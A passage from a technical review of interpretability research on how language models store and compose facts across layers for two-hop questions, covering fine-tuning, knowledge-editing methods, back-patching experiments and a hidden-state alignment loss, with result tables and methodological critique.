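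The reverse case, with a new fact as the second hop, is more informative about storage. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts*, tested both cases on OLMo-7B, another 32-layer model from 2024. In one dataset, the new fact is the first hop (John Doe lives in Tokyo), and the model must infer that the people in his city speak Japanese. In the other, the new fact is the second hop (the mayor of Tokyo is John Doe), and the model must infer that he is the mayor of the city that contains Senso-ji Temple.

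They first looked for the parts of the network where fine-tuning had stored usable information. For a component C, such as one layer's feed-forward block at one token position, the score is

I_C = R[W_C ← W′_C] − R

where R is the log-probability of the correct two-hop answer in the original model. The first term is the same quantity after C's weights W_C have been replaced by their fine-tuned values W′_C, with everything else unchanged. (In practice, Feng and colleagues used a linear approximation.) For new first-hop facts, the score was high in the early and middle layers at the person's name. For new second-hop facts, it was high in the late layers at the last token.

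To check this, they froze either the first 24 layers or the last 8 during fine-tuning. In a variant, they trained all the layers and then reset some of them to their original weights. The table gives the average rank of the correct answer among 20 options, where 0 means that it always came first and 9.5 is guessing:

| Layers frozen or reset | New first-hop fact: recall | New first-hop fact: two-hop use | New second-hop fact: recall | New second-hop fact: two-hop use |
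|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.80 |
| First 24 frozen | 0.00 | 6.50 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Last 8 frozen | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 6.60 |
| First 24 reset afterwards | 5.10 | 8.40 | 0.95 | 1.85 |
| Last 8 reset afterwards | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 6.30 |

With the last 8 layers frozen during fine-tuning, the model recalled perfectly that John Doe is the mayor of Tokyo but could hardly use this fact as a second hop. With the first 24 frozen instead, recall was still perfect and the model could use the fact as a second hop, even better than after ordinary fine-tuning. New first-hop facts showed the opposite pattern. The second-hop results are the clearest support for the storage explanation from a pretrained model, because the choice of layers to train affected how well the model could use the facts in a chain but not how well it recalled them.

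The results also conflict with a premise of the original argument, that training doesn't store a fact in layers where it isn't needed. The training data never used the new facts as second hops, and the first 24 layers could have learned them alone. Yet resetting all but the last 8 layers after ordinary fine-tuning barely affected two-hop use, so those 8 layers held a usable copy. This is probably because training adjusts every layer at once, and eight passes over 20 facts are too few to remove most redundant copies. The small transformers trained for thousands of passes, long enough for weight decay to remove them.

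Resetting the first 24 layers damaged recall far more than resetting the last 8, so facts aren't spread evenly over the layers. This weakens another of Balesni and colleagues' arguments, that a problem with order alone should leave accuracy near 50%. They assume an even spread, which would put half of all pairs in the right order by luck. If most facts sit mainly in the earlier layers, a problem with order could push accuracy well below 50%. The staged experiment doesn't depend on an even spread.

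Feng and colleagues and Balesni and colleagues both got a second-hop fact into later layers, but only Feng and colleagues found that the model could then compose it with the first. The most obvious difference is the bridge entity, which was a famous city in Feng and colleagues' test and a newly invented person in Balesni and colleagues' test. This suggests that composition requires the later layers to have both the fact and a familiar form of its subject.

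The model could have answered without first working out the city. Senso-ji Temple and Tokyo are so closely associated that their hidden states may already be similar, and every fact in the second dataset is about a mayor, so the model could have gone straight from the temple to the name it had learned for Tokyo. Ranking 20 options is also easier than producing an answer. Feng and colleagues report the freezing results only for OLMo. In Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2 7B, new facts were harder to use as second hops than as first hops, and success depended heavily on the learning rate.

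### Edits to early layers

Research on knowledge editing, which changes individual facts in a trained model, gives similar results. Many editing methods alter the feed-forward weights in a few early layers, where models look up facts about a subject named in the prompt. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) applied one such method, PMET, to the 2021 model GPT-J-6B in *Locate-then-edit for Multi-hop Factual Recall under Knowledge Editing*. One example edit changes the capital of Spain from Madrid to Hartford. The edited model answered 64.3% of two-hop questions correctly when the edited fact was the first hop, but 2.9% when it was the second, as in a question about the capital of the country where Barcelona is located.

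The second kind of question isn't much harder in itself. Before editing, the model gave the original answers to 50.6% of the first kind and 41.7% of the second. For questions in a larger test set that used the fact in a late hop, the model gave the old answer 44.3% of the time before editing and 41.9% after, so the edit hardly changed whatever produces "Madrid" in these questions.

Zhang, Li and colleagues attribute this to a separate copy of the fact in deeper layers. They found that at the last token of a two-hop question, information about the bridge entity peaks in layers 15–17 and information about the answer in layers 21–24. Suppressing the bridge entity in the feed-forward outputs of layers 17–21 made those outputs favor the answer less. In this model, pretraining apparently stored the capital of Spain a second time where second hops can use it, as the storage explanation requires.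 Some of the old answers may instead come from a direct association between Barcelona and Madrid.

Their own method, IFMET, adds a second edit in deeper layers, using a two-hop prompt that ends with the edited fact. By removing one ingredient at a time, they separated the effect of the layer from that of the prompt. These are the accuracies on multi-hop questions:

| Editing procedure | Accuracy |
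|---|---|
| PMET only: early layers, single-fact prompt | 15.9% |
| Second edit in early layers, two-hop prompt | 15.1% |
| Second edit in deeper layers, single-fact prompt | 17.7% |
| Second edit in deeper layers, two-hop prompt | 28.4% |

Editing deeper layers with a single-fact prompt barely helped, and editing early layers with a two-hop prompt barely helped either. The improvement came from editing deeper layers with a two-hop prompt. This resembles Balesni and colleagues' result that storing a fact in deeper layers does little if the model learns it only with the subject's name in the text. The improvement should be read with caution because the two-hop prompts use facts from the same collection as the test questions. If a prompt contained the same first hop as a test question, the edit would have taught the model that answer directly.

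More recent models show the same weakness. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, 2026) tested AlphaEdit, a newer early-layer editing method, on Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen3-8B. When the subject of the edited fact was a bridge entity that the question did not name, the edited models answered only 2% to 12% of the questions correctly.

Ordinary fine-tuning, with small trainable additions to every layer, did far better in the same study, answering 81% to 89% of two-hop questions whose answer was the newly learned object. This fits Feng and colleagues' finding that fine-tuning also puts new facts into the late layers. But the figure probably overstates how well the models compose, because fine-tuning on one fact made them forget most of the facts they had known with the same relation, leaving only 26% to 42% correct. A model that now answers "Hartford" to any question about a capital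 will correctly answer the one about the capital of Barcelona's country without working out the country.

### Sending a hidden state back to earlier layers

In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) studied six models from 2023 and 2024 without changing their weights. They examined failures on questions about real facts, such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". They kept only cases where the model knew both facts separately (here, that John Lennon performed "Imagine" and that his spouse was Yoko Ono) but failed on the combined question. They also removed questions that the model could answer with either the song title or the first relation ("the performer of") left out, because it might be using a shortcut.

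To locate the two hops, they used Patchscopes, a method that inserts a hidden state into a separate prompt and has the model describe the entity that state represents. They could often decode Lennon from the hidden state at the song title in the early layers. The final answer usually appeared in later layers, at the last token of the question. If the second hop happens only in later layers, those layers may no longer contain the fact it needs.

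Biran and colleagues tested this with a procedure they call back-patching:

1. They ran the question through the model and recorded the hidden state at one token after a later layer.
2. They ran the same question again and inserted that state at the same token in an earlier layer.
3. They let the remaining layers run as usual and checked the answer.

The inserted state then passes through some of the same layers a second time, somewhat as in a looped model but without any training for it. The table shows the share of failed questions that back-patching could correct. The number of layer pairs is a calculation from the depth of each model:

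| Model | Possible layer pairs | Patching the end of the first hop | Patching the last token |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 496 | 41% | 42% |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 780 | 32% | 36% |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 496 | 39% | 47% |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 3,160 | 57% | 58% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 496 | 66% | 56% |
| Pythia 12B | 630 | 63% | 62% |

These percentages are much less impressive than they look, because a question counts as corrected if any pair of layers gives the right answer. If each patch had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of giving the right answer by luck, trying 496 pairs would correct 39% of the questions. Real patches aren't independent, so lucky hits are rarer than this. The number of pairs also doesn't explain all the differences between models, since Pythia 6.9B has less than a sixth as many pairs as LLaMA 3 70B but does better when the patch is at the end of the first hop. Still, the figures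 are an upper limit reached by choosing the best layers separately for each question, and Biran and colleagues say that back-patching isn't a practical way to answer questions. Choosing one pair of layers on some questions and testing it on others would show how much of the effect is real.

Even if the effect is real, it could have several causes. The patched state may reach earlier layers that hold the missing fact, as the storage explanation suggests, or it may simply get more layers of processing. In LLaMA 2 13B, patches at the end of the first hop succeeded most often when the state came from the lower layers, where the model is still computing the bridge entity. Many of those patches probably repaired the first hop. Patches at the last token fit the storage explanation better because they tended to move states from upper layers to lower ones.

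Evidence is mixed on whether models resolve the bridge entity too late, as the title "Hopping Too Late" suggests. In LLaMA 3 8B, the bridge entity first became decodable at layer 8.9 on average when the model answered correctly and at layer 11.9 when it failed. The difference was only 0.2 layers in LLaMA 2 7B, and in LLaMA 2 13B and Pythia 6.9B the bridge entity appeared slightly earlier when the model failed.

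### Answers that appear before the bridge entity

All of these tests assume that the model resolves the bridge entity first and the answer in higher layers. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, challenge this picture. They applied Patchscopes to questions with up to four hops that GPT-J-6B and Llama 3 8B had answered correctly, and recorded the first layer at which each entity could be decoded. The averages, before filtering out noisy readings, were:

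| Model | Hops | First bridge entity, at the subject | Final answer, at the last token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J-6B | 2 | 4.4 | 8.4 |
| GPT-J-6B | 3 | 3.6 | 5.1 |
| GPT-J-6B | 4 | 5.4 | 9.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 2 | 4.6 | 10.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 3 | 4.1 | 4.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 4 | 5.6 | 4.2 |

In Llama 3, the answer to four-hop questions became decodable before the first bridge entity. Liu and colleagues conclude that a model can recall likely answers early from the wording of the question and select among them in later layers, instead of working through the hops in order. They think back-patching works by strengthening this early recall.

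They found no such inversion in two-hop questions, so their results don't contradict the lower-then-upper order for the task on which the storage explanation is based. It's also unclear how much the early answers matter for longer chains. When Liu and colleagues disrupted the early layers at the last few tokens, GPT-J's answers suffered more than when they disrupted the subject. In Llama 3, the model with the clearest inversion, the effect was much weaker than at the subject. An early answer may often be a plausible guess that the model would have replaced or confirmed anyway.

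### Replacing the bridge state

Shi's main experiments again examine the form of the bridge entity, using new facts in the first hop. For example, a model learns that a person is now a citizen of Japan, then must name the head of state of that person's country. After ordinary fine-tuning, the three models recalled 97% to 100% of the new facts but answered only 30% of these two-hop questions correctly. They had answered 51% to 54% correctly on the same chains with the original facts.

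The hidden state had hardly moved toward Japan at the words that describe the bridge, such as "the country of citizenship of" followed by the person's name. At layer 24 of 28 in Qwen2.5, it was closer to the new country than to the old one in only 38% of cases. Shi then replaced this state with the original model's hidden state for the new country's name in a neutral sentence. This raised Qwen2.5's accuracy on a fill-in-the-blank version of the questions from 21–28% to about 55%, with smaller gains in the other two models. Inserting the state for the old country or an unrelated one gave at most 20% accuracy.

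The patch changes no weights, so the models must already have stored the second fact where the second hop could use it. For new first-hop facts, much of the failure therefore comes from the bridge state, as in Ye and colleagues' small transformers before they learn to answer OI queries correctly.

In a separate test on the unedited Qwen2.5, inserting the right entity at layers 2–10 restored most of the second hop, but inserting it at late layers did not. Cutting attention showed that later tokens continue to draw on the bridge position until about layer 24, so late patches don't fail merely because later tokens have stopped using that position. The layers just above the bridge state may first have to look up facts about Japan at that position, which the late layers may be unable to do. That would be a storage limit of the kind Biran and colleagues proposed, but it's also possible that too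 few layers remain after a late patch to finish the computation.

Shi turned the patch into a training method called LEGIBLE, which adds this term to the usual loss:

L_read = ‖h_t(d) − e_t(o)‖² / ‖e_t(o)‖²

Here h_t(d) is the hidden state at layer t for a description d of the bridge, and e_t(o) is the original model's state at the same layer when it reads the name of the new entity o. Another term keeps the states for other subjects of the same relation unchanged. Training uses no two-hop questions, yet accuracy on them rose from 30% to between 62% and 71%, higher than for the models' original knowledge.

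The result depends on which state is used as the target. Shi also tried pulling the bridge toward the entity's output or input embedding, with everything else the same, and accuracy stayed between 22% and 27%. This helps explain why Balesni and colleagues' extra losses failed, since they used much the same targets. In looped models, by contrast, a decoded embedding works well because it enters layers that normally receive embeddings.

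Shi's fine-tuned Llama 3 8B correctly answered 17% of Balesni and colleagues' questions about invented people and real things, close to the 20% they originally reported. With LEGIBLE it answered 49% correctly, compared with 67% when the question named the real entity directly. The form of the bridge state therefore accounted for most of the gap that Balesni and colleagues had left unexplained.

Shi attributes the failure to writing rather than reasoning, but the method has been shown to work only where the second fact was already usable. It hasn't been tried on Balesni and colleagues' fully invented chains, where both facts are new and the model has no established internal state for "Hay" to use as the loss's target. A suitable test would combine the two methods by training the later layers on Hay's birthplace and aligning the state for Russ's spouse with the fine-tuned model's state for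 "Hay".
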